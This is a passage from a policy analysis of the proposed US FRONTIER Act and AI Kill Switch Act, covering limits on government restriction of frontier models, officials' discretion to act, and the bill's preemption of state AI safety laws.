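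The FRONTIER Act would also bar anyone in the government, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through section 8. This answers much of Bullock's complaint that in June the government improvised with laws not designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process. But officials could still avoid section 8 by giving a different reason. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, and a future Secretary might use export controls again on that basis. A developer could reply that catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason, and a court would have to decide which explanation to believe.

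Officials may also fail to use the power when they should. Both bills allow an order but do not require one. Bullock notes that Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, so a developer on good terms with the administration might have little to fear. If the Secretary had to answer an auditor's warning in writing, Congress could at least see when officials had decided not to act.

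### The displacement of state law

Some critics of the FRONTIER Act object that it would override state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that deal with transparency, incident reports or audits. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas. States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, so the bill would not necessarily block lawsuits over harm like the one California brought against OpenAI. The AI Kill Switch Act does not override state safety laws.

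The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Uniform standards would spare developers from writing several versions of the same report. Bullock opposed the much broader limits on state law in the sponsors' earlier draft, but wrote that replacing state rules on these particular subjects with strong federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise". The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that compromise than the earlier draft did.

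Khan is concerned that if Congress cancels state rules before the federal ones work, there may be a period with neither. The FRONTIER Act creates this risk because its ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum standards and large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving each state rule in force until its federal replacement applied.

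Trahan proposed a different change in an outline on November 19. It would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. The change would be hard for Obernolte to accept if he wants a single national standard. Trahan had not published a revised bill by the end of November.
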